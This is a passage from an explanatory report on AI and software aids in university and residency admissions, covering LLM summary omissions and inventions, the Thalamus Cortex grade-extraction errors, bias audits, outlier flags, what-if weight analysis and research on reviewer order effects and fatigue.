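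To summarize letters and essays, the software can either copy passages or write new text. Copying avoids invented wording, but a copied sentence can mislead if the summary omits a qualification in the next sentence. New text is shorter and can connect a letter to the transcript, but an LLM may add something that is in neither document. Ideally, each statement links to the passage it is based on, which helps a reviewer catch inventions but not omissions.

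Reviewers who can also ask software questions about the file, as at Syracuse, may recover some of what the summary leaves out. Such software typically searches the documents for relevant passages, and an LLM writes an answer from them. But a reviewer has to suspect that something is missing before asking about it.

Summarising can also turn into evaluating. For example, the software evaluates an applicant if it calls her "an inconsistent student" instead of listing the "two Cs in her second year" on her transcript. This distinction may affect the system's legal status in the EU, but software can favour one decision without using evaluative words.

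### Two accurate summaries of one file

A hypothetical applicant to an engineering programme had a grade average of 3.8 in her first year of high school, 2.9 in her second and 3.8 in her third. In the second year her father was ill and she worked 20 hours a week at a garage. She has taken three of the 14 advanced courses her school offers. Her physics teacher calls her the most inventive student he has taught, but says she often hands in work late. Her essay is about rebuilding a motorcycle engine, and she belongs to no school clubs.

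One summary might read: "The applicant has a grade average of 3.5, with a fall to 2.9 in the second year, and took three of the 14 advanced courses available. The physics teacher reports late work. The file lists no school clubs."

Another summary might read: "The applicant had a 3.8 grade average in two of three years. In the other year, there was illness in the family and the applicant worked 20 hours a week. The applicant was the physics teacher's most inventive student and rebuilt a motorcycle engine."

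Every statement in both summaries is true, but a reviewer who saw only the first would probably reject the applicant, while one who saw only the second might want to interview her. A longer summary could include everything, but it would probably save the reviewer little time over reading the file.

A university can reduce this problem by deciding in advance what every summary must contain, such as the grade trend, the courses available, any job or family duties, and the strongest praise and criticism in each letter. Someone at the university then makes that choice openly and for every applicant. A fixed list will still miss things nobody expected, especially about unusual applicants.

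### The summaries reviewers already write

In *Making a Pecan Pie*, Talkad Sukumar, Metoyer and He (2018) studied how human reviewers summarise files at a highly selective private university in the US. They interviewed four reviewers, watched each of them think aloud over a sample application, and observed a mock committee meeting. The university received about 20,000 applications a year, and each reviewer read 1,000 to 2,000 of them in about four months.

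Reviewers recorded their findings on a "decision sheet", which had spaces for comments and ratings and used hundreds of abbreviations for courses and activities. They seemed to think of reviewing as filling in this sheet, but they considered much more while reading than they wrote down. By the time the committee met, they had probably forgotten much of their reasoning and relied on the sheet. The committee left most recommendations unchanged, so a point missing from the sheet was unlikely to affect the result.

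Some of the reviewers' remarks show what a software summary could easily miss. One reviewer noticed that a student ranked ninth in the school had no letter from the guidance counselor, and wondered why. Another thought an applicant had founded so many non-profits that it looked "a bit contrived". A program that lists what is in a file may overlook the missing letter and report the non-profits as an achievement.

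Talkad Sukumar and colleagues proposed replacing some of the text with visual displays. A test score could appear as a point on a scale showing the range for admitted students, and colours could mark required courses on the transcript. The software could also chart grade trends, which reviewers worked out by hand and could get wrong. Reviewers could attach snapshots of these charts and of essay passages to the decision sheet, with links back to the file.

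A chart of all the grades is better than a written summary in that nobody has to choose which grades to mention. The invented applicant's poor second year and her recovery would both be visible. The snapshots would still reflect the reviewer's choices, but a colleague could follow the link and read what came before and after. The researchers did not build or test these displays and acknowledged that nobody knew how the displays would change the review.

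### Syracuse and NC State

According to Syracuse University's announcement, AI will "conduct the first review" of transcripts. The university expects this to speed up decisions and give admissions staff more time with applicants. The university says it stores applicants' data securely and does not use that data to train AI models.

Syracuse also says it tested the tools carefully, using earlier applications with personal information removed. Higher Ed Dive reports no test results, and the university did not immediately answer the outlet's questions, including one about which software it uses. This leaves unclear what Syracuse counted as an error, how many it found, or whether anyone checked the summaries for omissions. Removing personal information protects past applicants, but if the system now sees names, the tests could not have shown whether a name affects the summary.

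*AI is new tool for some universities and colleges* (Holman, 2025) reports that North Carolina State University, which received more than 49,000 applications for its 2025 first-year class, also uses AI to summarise key data from the application and transcript. A person then reads the essay and reviews the whole application. Don Hunt, who oversees enrollment there, said that national organisations were discussing how well AI works in admissions, its possible bias and how open colleges should be about using it. Holman mentions no tests of NC State's own system.

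NC State's process should protect applicants against some bad summaries, since a person is supposed to read the whole file. But the reviewer sees the summary first, and it could influence how they read the rest. Syracuse says its staff still review every application, but it is unclear from the reported announcement whether they read each essay and letter in full.

Universities can avoid some reading errors by not using scanned transcripts. Rutgers University–New Brunswick, which receives more than 60,000 applications, asks applicants to enter their own grades, and a system then recalculates their average and creates an academic profile for reviewers, according to Poets&Quants for Undergrads' *2024 Checklist For Prospective College Applicants*. Applicants can mistype a grade or lie about it, so the university has to check the official transcript at some point. The University of Pennsylvania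 uses AI to help interpret grading scales, and staff review the results before they affect a file.

### Wrong grades in Thalamus Cortex

The best-documented errors come from outside university admissions. Cortex, made by Thalamus, helps US hospitals review applications for residency, the training doctors do after medical school. The Association of American Medical Colleges arranged for every programme in its application service to have Cortex free from July 2025. One feature reads students' grades for core clerkships (hospital training in fields such as surgery) and converts them to percentiles.

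A good reason to want summaries of the file is that few reviewers could remember what honours means at each medical school. Schools use more than 40 grading scales, and among those that give honours, the share of students who receive them in a clerkship ranges from 5 to 99.9 percent.

Soon after the 2025 season opened, users reported that Cortex was showing some wrong grades. Thalamus acknowledged this in *Cortex Core Clerkship Grades and Transcript Normalization* (2025). Ten days later, Thalamus' *A Community Update on Cortex Transcript Normalization* (2025) attributed the errors to OCR misreading poor or misaligned scans, and said "AI hallucination" was not the cause. The original transcripts were always available in Cortex, and programmes could not filter, sort or reject applicants by the extracted grades.

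To fix the errors, the company ran the affected transcripts through three OpenAI models and compared the results. It also began extracting grades from a second document, the medical school's evaluation of the student, and checked both sources against about 20,000 grades. It now claims accuracy above 99.3 percent. If a transcript had seven clerkship grades and errors were independent, an error rate of 0.7 percent would put at least one wrong grade on about 5 percent of transcripts (1 − 0.993^7 ≈ 0.048). Bad scans tend to produce several errors at once, so the real share would probably be lower.

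By its own count, Thalamus had received only ten reports of wrong grades among more than 4,000 customer inquiries, and it said that in every case reviewers had found the correct grade in the official documents. This is weak reassurance, because people report an error only if they notice it, usually by checking the original. The company also said that only about 10 percent of programmes had so far used Cortex to evaluate and select applicants, and that there was no evidence of any effect on interviews.

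Thalamus did not email applicants about the problem, to avoid causing "unnecessary panic". It later apologised to those who would have liked to know. It also promised a portal for the following season where applicants and medical schools could see and confirm the extracted grades. That would be a valuable check, since applicants know their own grades and have a strong reason to correct mistakes that hurt them.

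#### Reviewers who stop opening the file

After the errors, Thalamus strongly encouraged reviewers to verify all information against the official transcript. Its earlier description of the method had listed "analysis of grades without manual review of a transcript" as one of the tool's key features. On its product page *Cortex Application Screening*, Thalamus also claims more than 95 percent accuracy, so that faculty need not search through hard-to-interpret transcripts.

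Following both kinds of advice is difficult. According to the AAMC, Cortex halves screening time on average. Some of the time saved could come from a clearer layout, but a reviewer who checked every grade against the transcript would save less.

Reading transcripts by hand is slow and also produces errors. CollegeVine, a company that sells software to colleges, surveyed more than 250 application readers, whose median estimate was 20 minutes per transcript. At that rate, 10,000 transcripts would take over 3,300 hours. Faced with this workload, some officials want people to do less checking. Rick Clark, a senior admissions official at Georgia Tech, described initial screening by an AI model in which "a human just sort of spot checks it".

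A university could have the software record whether reviewers still open the original documents. It could also put deliberate errors into summaries of practice files and count how many the reviewers catch. If they caught only half, the university would know that the advice to verify everything was not working.

### Omissions and inventions

Summaries of essays and letters are harder to check than extracted grades, because there is no official list of what a good summary should contain. Two measures that Thalamus uses for grades can still help. Precision is the share of extracted items that are correct, and recall is the share of items in the source that the software found.

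To test a summary of an essay, experienced reviewers could first agree on which facts matter. If they listed ten and the summary contained six of them plus one invented fact, its precision would be 6/7, or 86 percent, and its recall would be 6/10, or 60 percent. A university that checked only for false statements would find the invented fact but miss the four omissions.

Research on life stories suggests that LLM summaries can omit or distort the facts holistic reviewers care about most. Subbiah, Mian and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Story Gets Told?*, had LLMs summarise 154 interviews in which American adults described the main chapters of their lives. One man described early academic success and the family problems that preceded his addiction, but a summary stated that his entire life had revolved around addiction. Another summary turned a Black interviewee's account of growing up with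 few positive experiences of white people into "hatred for white people".

The errors don't always make someone look worse. The researchers print a human summary of one woman's story next to a summary by Llama-8B, a small language model. The human included her parents' money problems, her brothers' severe illnesses, and a first job she turned down because the training overwhelmed her. The model listed "resilience" as a theme but left all of this out, describing a happy childhood followed by a successful career as a secretary.

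If a university applicant had the same history, a summary could leave out context that holistic review is supposed to consider. But the interviews averaged about 3,500 words, much longer than most application essays, so a summary of an essay should not have to leave out as much. Privacy rules also limited the researchers to freely available models that could run on secure computers, and commercial systems may do better.

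### Bias in wording and content

Subbiah and colleagues also found that the speaker's race and gender could affect how models summarised a story. They saw signs of a stereotype against men expressing emotion. Other research on this problem comes mainly from hiring, where researchers can give the same résumé different names and compare the summaries.

In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) compared nearly a million summaries that four LLMs wrote of invented résumés, using names associated with eight combinations of race and gender. Each summary was supposed to have three sentences of facts and a fourth assessing how well the candidate suited a job. The facts stayed largely the same when the name changed. The fourth sentence varied more, but the average tone of the summaries differed between groups by less than 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1. The variation was concentrated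 in a small share of summaries whose wording changed a lot.

In a simulation, another LLM then judged the candidates using these summaries. Changing the name made some judgements less stable without consistently favouring one group. A fairness check that compares acceptance rates could miss this. If changing the names of 1,000 applicants turned 20 rejections into acceptances and 20 acceptances into rejections, the acceptance rate would stay the same, even though the outcome depended on the name for 40 people. To find these cases, a university would have to compare summaries of each file under different names.

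An earlier test of résumé summaries, *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (2025), found almost no differences by gender, but it found some differences by race in all but one of the models tested. Mixtral 8x7B was the most affected, with a significant racial difference in 16.76 percent of the statistical comparisons. As with the admissions audits, newer models may behave differently.

The hiring results suggest that a university should hide applicants' names and tell the software to leave out any overall assessment, where names had the most effect. Hiding names may not be enough, though. In *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), 18 models judged anonymised résumés written for Singapore. The models inferred ethnicity partly from languages and gender partly from hobbies, and résumés associated with Chinese and white men did better than those associated with Malay and Indian women. The models were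 selecting candidates rather than summarising, but an admissions file has even more of these clues. Leaving hobbies and languages out of the summary would omit part of what reviewers are supposed to consider.

### Flags for unusual applicants

One way to find F2's wildcards is to measure how much each applicant differs from the people a programme has admitted before. The software divides the difference in each feature by that feature's standard deviation (its typical spread among applicants), so that grades and years of work are on a comparable scale. It then squares the results, adds them up and takes the square root.

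For example, suppose the standard deviation is 0.3 for grade average and two years for work experience, and the most similar past student has a 3.7 average and four years of work. An applicant with a 3.1 average and eight years of work is two standard deviations away on both features, so the distance is √(2² + 2²), or about 2.8. Another applicant, with a 2.5 average and four years of work, is four standard deviations away on grades and zero on work experience, so the distance is 4.

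The second applicant is more unusual by this measure, but only because the grades are so low. A file can be unusual because the applicant has rare talent, is unprepared for the course, or has a mistake in their data. If a clerk typed 80 years of work instead of eight, that applicant would top the list. Finding such mistakes is useful, and may be the most reliable use of these flags.

A distance also depends on what the data include. For example, the workshop's crude count of awards could make the winner of a national prize look ordinary. Applicants from countries or colleges with few past admissions to the programme could be flagged repeatedly. The flags might give them a fairer reading or make reviewers see them as a risk.

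#### Uncertain predictions

A model could also flag applicants whose outcome it cannot predict confidently. Zhang and colleagues mention research on models that learn when to defer to people. In admissions, a person should judge every file anyway, so a flag could instead prompt a longer reading or a second reviewer.

The simplest version flags applicants whose predicted probability of admission is close to 50 percent. These applicants are often borderline rather than unusual. A model can also wrongly predict a probability near 0 or 100 percent for someone unlike anyone in its training data. In a weighted sum like GRADE's, an applicant might lose four points for poor grades and gain one for remarkable research, for a total of −3. The formula converts that total to a 5 percent chance of admission, however few such applicants were in the training data.

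GRADE's results show this weakness. Reviewers made their largest corrections to files that GRADE had scored well below the range for full review, and a flag for borderline cases would have missed those files.

Training several models on different samples of past applicants can help separate the two kinds of uncertainty. If ten models all give an applicant about 50 percent, the case is probably close. If their estimates range from 10 to 90 percent, the past data are not enough to determine how to treat someone like this. The models may agree and be wrong, especially if they all lack the same information, such as the essay.

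#### Unusual and promising

Reviewers already have ways to pick out such applicants. At the university that Talkad Sukumar and colleagues studied, reviewers sent files they were unsure about for a second review. The university also wanted its class to be "well-lopsided", meaning it included people who excelled at one activity as well as all-rounders. Software could flag applicants who are exceptional in one respect and ordinary in others. This rule is closer to what F2 wanted than flagging applicants who differ from past students, because it specifies a strength. Somebody would still have to decide which strengths count and how to measure them.

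Whatever the method, each flag should include the reason for it. A reviewer who reads "Eight years of work, more than almost any past student" knows what to look at, whereas one reviewer might take "wildcard" as praise and another as a warning. Reviewers should read files without a flag the same way as before, or the flags will determine who gets a full review.

A university could test whether flagged applications deserve extra attention. If it flagged 2 percent of 20,000 applications, rereading each for 20 minutes would take about 133 hours. Reviewers could spend the same time rereading 400 other files chosen at random, without knowing which files had been flagged. If they then admitted 20 more of the flagged applicants but only four more of the others, the software would be identifying people whom reviewers had undervalued, at least by their own later judgement. If the numbers were about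 the same, any benefit would come from the extra reading, and the university could drop the software.

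## What-if analysis and checks for reviewer bias

Summaries and flags help a reviewer with one file at a time. The two aids that students proposed, P7's what-if analysis and P1's bias check, are meant to show patterns across many files, such as how heavily a reviewer relies on test scores or whether they mark down applicants from certain schools. A reviewer can easily miss these patterns when reading files one by one.

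### What-if analysis, step by step

First, a program fits a simple model to the ratings that a reviewer or committee gave past applicants. The model is usually a weighted score, like the workshop's linear regression:

*S* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

Each *x* is a feature, such as grades, and each *w* is the weight given to that feature. If all the features use the same scale, the largest weights roughly indicate what counted most. The user then changes one weight, recalculates every score, and sees who would get a place and how each group of applicants would fare.

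Suppose a programme has two places and five applicants. Its past ratings fit a score that gives weights of 0.3 to grades, 0.5 to a test and 0.2 to work experience, with all three marked from 0 to 10. The committee wants to know what would happen if the weight on the test fell to 0.2.

| Applicant | First in family at university | Grades | Test | Work | Score with test weight 0.5 | Score with test weight 0.2 |
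|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | No | 9 | 9 | 6 | 8.4 | 5.7 |
| Ben | No | 6 | 10 | 4 | 7.6 | 4.6 |
| Carla | Yes | 9 | 6 | 8 | 7.3 | 5.5 |
| Dev | Yes | 8 | 5 | 9 | 6.7 | 5.2 |
| Ewa | No | 7 | 7 | 3 | 6.2 | 4.1 |

Carla's first score, for example, is 0.3 × 9 + 0.5 × 6 + 0.2 × 8 = 7.3. Lowering the test weight reduces everyone's score, but admission depends only on the order. Ana keeps her place and Carla takes Ben's, so one of the two first-generation applicants gets in, where neither did before. Ben and Carla tie when the test weight is 0.425. If the programme dropped the test, Dev would overtake Ana as well, and both places would go to first-generation applicants.

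A reviewer who saw these results before opening any applications, as P7 proposed, could decide whether they had meant to give the test so much weight, though the calculation cannot determine the right weight.

P1 asked for something similar, a sliding scale for the importance of each feature. Showing the affected applicants next to the sliders would help, because people's views can change when they look at real cases. P7 had valued awards in principle but decided they were "completely irrelevant" after browsing Zhang and colleagues' profiles of past applicants.

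### Changing one applicant's details

Another kind of what-if question keeps the weights fixed and changes one applicant's details. With the original weights, Carla would have taken Ben's place if her test score had been 7 instead of 6, or if she had received two more points for work experience. Researchers call such statements counterfactual explanations, and software usually looks for the smallest change that would reverse the result.

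People do not always find the smallest change the most useful. Carla, for example, could retake a test within weeks but could not gain years of work experience by the next deadline. In a pilot with 20 online workers, *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) found that the smallest change matched the workers' preferred explanation only about 64 percent of the time.

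The user can also look for bias by changing a detail that should not matter, such as birthplace, as the audits of language models did. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) applies this idea to software that scores job applicants. For each decision, the method calculates how many points the protected attributes (such as race or sex) added or removed, and flags the decision if they changed the outcome. On two real datasets, it found biased decisions far better than a method that used group membership alone. Correcting the scores narrowed the gap between groups but did not close it, because the remaining features still carried information about the protected attributes.

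What-if analysis works well for software because the user is testing the same model that produces the score. With a human reviewer, it shows only what a model of that reviewer would do, and the actual reviewer may never have noticed the applicant's birthplace.

### Why neither analysis shows cause

A weight of 0.5 on test scores does not prove that they caused half of each rating, partly because features often rise and fall together. In the extreme case where each applicant's grade and test marks were identical, weights of 0.3 for grades and 0.5 for the test would give exactly the same scores as weights of 0.7 and 0.1, so we could not tell from past ratings which pair described the reviewer. Halving the test weight would reduce it by 0.25 in the first model but only 0.05 in the second, so the two what-if analyses could give different answers.

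Missing information causes a similar problem. A reviewer may favor essays about lessons learned at work, which applicants with long careers are more likely to write. If the model is not given the essays, it will put weight on years of work instead. This could explain part of the large weight on work experience in the workshop's model.

Weights are also unstable when they come from few decisions. BiasEye, Liu and colleagues' screening tool, lets a reviewer fit a model to as few as seven applications, although some sections of the file have more than a dozen attributes. Many different sets of weights could put seven applicants in the same order.

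Some of this instability remains even with thousands of files. For the US field experiment in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, the researchers trained two models with the same features on slightly different past data. The models were about equally accurate overall, but they placed over 70 percent of the applicants in different tenths of the ranking.

A what-if tool could show this uncertainty by refitting the model on, say, 100 random samples of past files. If Carla beat Ben in only 55 of the 100 versions, the committee would have little reason to draw conclusions from any single version. Even stable weights describe only past applicants, and different people might apply if a programme stopped counting the test.

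### A test with non-experts

*Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2019) tested whether people understand an admissions model better when they can change an applicant's details. The researchers invented 100 applicants whose features matched published statistics for a public university. Two of the researchers sorted the applicants into four categories, from strong reject to strong accept, and the team trained a linear model on the results.

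They then recruited people in the US through an online marketplace and analysed 199 responses. About 70 percent of these participants said they knew little or nothing about algorithms. Each person received one of five versions of the explanation at random. The simplest listed the attributes the model considered. The other four showed applicants with the model's decisions. Two of these let participants change an applicant's details and see whether the decision changed, while the other two had fixed profiles. One interactive version and one fixed version also had a bar chart of how much each attribute contributed.

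Participants answered 12 questions, such as which of two higher test scores would help an applicant more. Some attributes had no names, so that they could not guess that better grades help. The table gives average results, calculated from Cheng and colleagues' statistical estimates.

| Version | Correct answers out of 12 | Minutes spent |
|---|---|---|
| List of attributes only | 4.6 | 4.8 |
| Fixed profiles | 5.2 | 5.9 |
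| Fixed profiles with chart | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| Adjustable profiles | 6.9 | 10.0 |
| Adjustable profiles with chart | 7.5 | 11.9 |

The adjustable profiles added about two correct answers, and the chart added about one. Cheng and colleagues write that all four versions beat the simple list, but by their figures the small gain from fixed profiles without a chart could be due to chance. Even the most successful group got more than a third of the questions wrong and spent over twice as long as the people who saw only the list.

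People who could adjust profiles also felt they understood the model better, by about half a point on a seven-point scale. The chart improved people's answers but didn't make them feel better informed, perhaps because it showed how complicated the model was. A university that asked reviewers only whether a tool was clear could therefore underrate a useful chart.

None of the versions changed how much participants trusted the algorithm. Some disliked a machine making the final decision, and others thought a person would notice exceptions that the algorithm would miss. The researchers had described the algorithm as making automated decisions, so reviewers who make the final decision themselves might react differently. More trust is also not always better, since a reviewer who discovers a bias in a model should trust it less. Participants did not judge real applications, so the experiment cannot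 show whether understanding a model leads to fairer decisions.

### Files on which reviewer and model disagree

One bias check, which develops P1's idea for the workshop's profile screen, lists the files where a reviewer's rating is furthest from a model's prediction. After a batch of files, the reviewer looks through the list for something the applicants have in common. A single disagreement is weak evidence of bias, but if 15 of the 20 files rated furthest below the prediction came from community college applicants, the reviewer should find out why.

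The model can learn from the committee's ratings or from the reviewer's own. A committee model shows where the reviewer departs from colleagues, and a personal model shows where they depart from their own usual standard. BiasEye uses personal models. The reviewer picks some scored applications, and the software pairs them up and learns from which applicant in each pair scored higher. It then predicts a score for every file and displays it as a coloured ring inside another ring for the reviewer's score, so a large difference stands out.

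In the trial of BiasEye, participants scored 40 applications to a master's programme and then had 20 minutes to revise their scores with the model's help. Of the 19 people whose sessions Liu and colleagues analysed, 17 used the model, and all 17 changed some scores. One had overlooked a mathematics contest in an application. Another kept her score because she thought the model might not have taken into account that the applicant came from an experimental class. But one participant gave a score of 1 where the model predicted about 5, then raised it without understanding the prediction.

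Participants did not look for mistakes among the files where their scores matched the predictions. One retrained the model using only applicants for whom his scores already matched its predictions. Agreement then increased, as one might expect whether or not his scores were fair.

### Comparing similar applicants

The other bias check compares how a reviewer rates similar applicants from different groups. Suppose a reviewer has read 100 files from city schools and 100 from rural schools, and has recommended the following numbers for admission.

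| | City schools | Rural schools |
|---|---|---|
| Higher grades | 36 of 60 (60%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |
| Lower grades | 8 of 40 (20%) | 7 of 70 (10%) |
| All applicants | 44 of 100 (44%) | 22 of 100 (22%) |

The overall gap is 22 percentage points, but much of it is because fewer of the rural applicants had high grades. Among applicants with similar grades, the gap is 10 points. A gap this large would occur by chance about one time in ten if the reviewer treated both groups alike, so it does not prove bias. With 1,000 files in the same proportions, chance would be very unlikely to explain the gap. This check therefore suits UCLA's reviewers, who read nearly that many files in a season, better than faculty members who read 50.

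The result also depends on what counts as similar. *The Disparate Impacts of College Admissions Policies on Asian American Applicants* (2023) describes a dispute over this in the court case against Harvard. Differences in admission rates shrank when an expert adjusted for admissions officers' overall ratings of applicants and their ratings of applicants' "personal qualities". Critics worry that the ratings of personal qualities may reflect racial bias. If so, adjusting for them would hide the bias that the comparison was meant to find. But leaving out a fair rating of a relevant quality could make an unbiased reviewer look biased.

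Instead of choosing a few features, software can look for each applicant's nearest matches in the whole file. Liu, Lee and Lim (2024), in *Understanding Fairness-Accuracy Trade-offs in Machine Learning Models*, did this with 870 real applications, using a language model to measure how similar their contents were. They calculated consistency as:

*C* = 1 − average of |*y* − *m*|

Here *y* is 1 if an applicant succeeded and 0 otherwise, and *m* is the share who succeeded among the five most similar applicants. If an applicant received an offer and so did three of the five most similar applicants, the difference between *y* and *m* is 0.4. Consistency was 56 percent for the university's admission recommendations and 60 percent for its offers, compared with between 75 and 81 percent for two models trained on the data. The researchers suggest that the lower human figures are a sign of cognitive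 bias.

That conclusion goes too far. A committee that gave offers by lottery to 30 percent of applicants would score 58 percent on average, close to the real committee's result. Yet one of the models matched the real offers 83 percent of the time, which would be difficult if the committee had chosen at random. More likely, the measure of similarity missed much of what the committee considered. It also favoured the models, because both relied on the same numerical representations of the files. Consistency alone is also a poor goal, because a program that rejected everyone would score 100 percent.

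Liu, Lee and Lim's more modest suggestion is to use disagreements between models and people to prompt another review. A list of pairs of similar applications with different outcomes could serve the same purpose. The reviewer could check whether anything in the two files justified the difference.

### When the model shares the bias

A bias check that relies on a committee model can spread the bias it is supposed to reduce. Suppose the committee has always taken a point off applicants from rural schools, so the model's predictions do the same. A reviewer who also takes off the point will match the predictions, and the software will not list those files. A colleague who treats rural applicants fairly will see their files on her list again and again, and may decide that she has been too generous.

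Defenders can reply that a model of a reviewer's own ratings can still expose inconsistency. If a reviewer takes a point off only half the rural applicants, the model will learn an average deduction of about half a point. Each rural applicant's rating will then be about half a point above or below the prediction, a sign that she has treated similar people differently. This check is useful, but it would miss a reviewer who took a point off every rural applicant, because her ratings would be consistent even though they were unfair.

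The weights can also reveal a consistent bias. If the model includes school type, a bias against rural schools will appear as a negative weight, which the committee can read and question. If the model omits school type, other features, such as the number of advanced courses, may act as proxies for it. It therefore makes sense to examine the weights and compare groups before asking reviewers to reconsider the files on which they disagree with the model.

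No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have given working admissions reviewers a what-if tool or feedback about their own bias. The US field experiment involved real admissions officers, but it varied the score beside each application and gave officers no feedback about their own habits. BiasEye's participants were students acting as reviewers. The hiring audit did not test whether its explanations change reviewers' decisions, leaving that to future research.

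A university could run such a test itself by giving feedback to a randomly chosen half of its reviewers midway through the season, then checking whether they treated similar applicants more evenly than the other half did for the rest of the season.

### Race and sex in bias checks

A university needs data on applicants' sex and race to compare how its reviewers treat different groups. In the United States, Title VI of the Civil Rights Act forbids universities that receive federal money from discriminating by race, colour or national origin, which is a good reason to make the comparison. But someone could also use the data to favour or disadvantage applicants because of their race, which the Supreme Court restricted in 2023.

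A what-if tool with a slider for race would be especially risky. *Affirmative Algorithms* (2020) explained the problem before the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling against race-conscious admissions. The Court had already rejected an explicit weight for race in *Gratz v. Bollinger*, a 2003 case about the University of Michigan, and any preference in an algorithm is a number that a court can inspect.

But leaving race out does not make a model neutral. In a simulation, *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) compared models that chose students by predicted college grades. When 14 percent of the students in both classes had a grade average below 2.75, Black students made up 7 percent of the class chosen by a model that ignored race and 19 percent of the class chosen by one that used it. High-school results predicted college success differently for Black and white students, so the model without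 race misranked some applicants. A bias check that used such a model as its standard could make the same mistake.

The most recent example of federal pressure is UNC-Chapel Hill's October 2026 agreement with the Trump administration to end several civil rights investigations. According to Higher Ed Dive, the university must, where possible, stop admissions officials from learning an applicant's race or other federally protected characteristics. It must also ban programmes that seek "race-based outcomes". The university did not admit wrongdoing. The agreement lasts until December 2028 and binds only UNC, but other universities may follow its terms to avoid an investigation.

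Under terms like these, a reviewer could hardly use a screen that filtered past decisions by ethnicity, as the workshop's tool allowed. A separate office might still be able to compare results by race after the decisions were final, and give reviewers only a general summary of its findings. The reported terms do not mention such checks, so this is an inference.

Responding to the findings with an instruction to admit more people from one group would invite a legal challenge. It would be easier to defend retraining a reviewer who had applied the same criterion more strictly to some applicants than to others.

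The UNC agreement does allow the university to consider poverty or a family's lack of education, unless it uses them inconsistently or deceptively to favour applicants with a protected characteristic. A what-if analysis of first-generation status, like the one involving Carla and Dev, would therefore be easier to defend than one about race, as long as the university was not using first-generation status as a substitute for race.

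## Pacing prompts and the order in which files are read

A reviewer with no bias against any group can still treat applicants unequally, because the same file may get a different rating depending on when the reviewer opens it and which files came before it. In the workshop, F5 proposed reminding reviewers to pace themselves or look at particular parts of a file. Whether these reminders would make ratings more consistent depends on the cause of the inconsistency, which is still partly in dispute.

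### Ratings that depend on earlier ratings

Simonsohn and Gino (2013), in *Daily Horizons*, analysed 9,323 interviews of applicants to an American business school between 2000 and 2009. The 31 interviewers worked for the admissions office, usually saw four or five people a day and scored each from 1 to 5. Simonsohn and Gino suspected that an interviewer who had already recommended three people that day would hesitate over a fourth, because four strong applicants in one day seem too many. But such days are bound to occur in a long season, so the three earlier recommendations are no reason to doubt the fourth applicant.

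The researchers estimated how scores in the third and later interviews of each day depended on the average score the interviewer had given earlier that day. They allowed for the interviewer's usual strictness, the time of the interview, and the applicant's test score, work experience and written application. When the earlier average was one standard deviation (0.75 points) higher, the next score was about 0.075 points lower. An applicant would have needed about 30 more points on the GMAT, the business school admission test, to make up the difference. The effect is small on a five-point scale, though it could decide a borderline case. It was about a third smaller when the researchers also included each day's second interview.

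They considered two other explanations. Stronger applicants might happen to come before weaker ones, but the earlier scores did not predict the next applicant's GMAT score or experience. Or an eloquent applicant might make the next one seem inarticulate, but then the separate ratings for qualities such as communication should show the effect too, and none did so reliably. Most of those estimates were still slightly negative, so a small contrast effect remains possible. Earlier scores had the strongest influence in the last interview of the day, as expected if interviewers were trying to balance the day's scores.

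It is also in question whether the data are genuine. Gino passed the school's files to Simonsohn, who later alleged, with other researchers, that some of her other papers contained falsified data. She denies this. In 2023, Simonsohn wrote that he believed the school's files were genuine, in a post on Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's co-authors describe the origin of their shared data. He had confirmed that many of the people named in the files attended the school, but the admissions office had changed its computer system and could no longer check the records.

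The weather may affect how reviewers weigh an application. Simonsohn (2007), in *Clouds Make Nerds Look Good*, studied 682 undergraduate applications to one university, each with recommendations from two reviewers. In about 80 percent of cases, the two reviewers read the file under different amounts of cloud. Academic ratings counted for more on cloudy days, and social ratings, such as leadership, counted for more on sunny days. Simonsohn estimated that the best cloud cover for an applicant, compared with the worst, raised the predicted probability of admission by an average of 11.9 percentage points. A more typical change in cloud cover made a difference of 2.7 points.

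The season does not seem to explain the effect, because average cloud cover on the same dates in other years had no reliable effect. But only 261 of the 1,364 recommendations were made on sunny days, and Simonsohn had no data on final decisions. A prompt about the weather would be of little use, since a reviewer could not tell how much to correct for it. Having two people read each file on different days helps more, because the weather is unlikely to be the same both times.

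### The dispute over fatigue

Reminders to rest are based on the assumption that tired reviewers judge less well. The best-known evidence for this comes from Israeli parole hearings. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) examined 1,112 rulings by eight judges over 50 days. At the start of a session, the judges ruled in favour of about 65 percent of prisoners. The share fell almost to zero by the end, then returned to about 65 percent after a food break. The researchers suggested that repeated decisions tire judges, who then prefer the easier option of leaving a prisoner's situation unchanged.

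This explanation works only if prisoners with weaker cases did not tend to appear late in a session. Danziger and colleagues argued that the order depended on when lawyers arrived, and that judges chose their breaks without knowing which cases came next. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011) obtained another 227 decisions, interviewed lawyers and a judge, and argued in *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions* that prisoners were more likely to have a lawyer present shortly after a break. Andreas Glöckner argued that judges who aim for a certain session length could produce a similar pattern. Favourable rulings took over seven minutes on average and refusals about five, so a judge who avoided starting long cases just before lunch would end the session with more refusals, however alert they were.

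Scientific American's *Hungry Judges Dispense Rough Justice* reported that Jeffrey Rachlinski, who studies judges' decisions at Cornell University, found the result too neat to be plausible and wanted to see it in another group of judges. The latest study, *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism* (Meier, Levav and colleagues, 2025), found a similar but weaker pattern in newly collected parole decisions from the same setting, made from 2005 to 2008. In their tests, neither the presence of lawyers nor the length of sessions explained it. This makes the pattern more likely to be real in these hearings, but it is not independent confirmation, because two of the four researchers had worked on the original study.

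*No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* (Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2025) found no such effect among nurses who answer Sweden's national medical advice line and rate how urgently each caller needs care. Calls reach the available nurses more or less at random, so tired and rested nurses get similar patients. The researchers compared nurses on the morning shift with those who had recently started the afternoon shift, while the shifts overlapped. They also compared calls before and after breaks.

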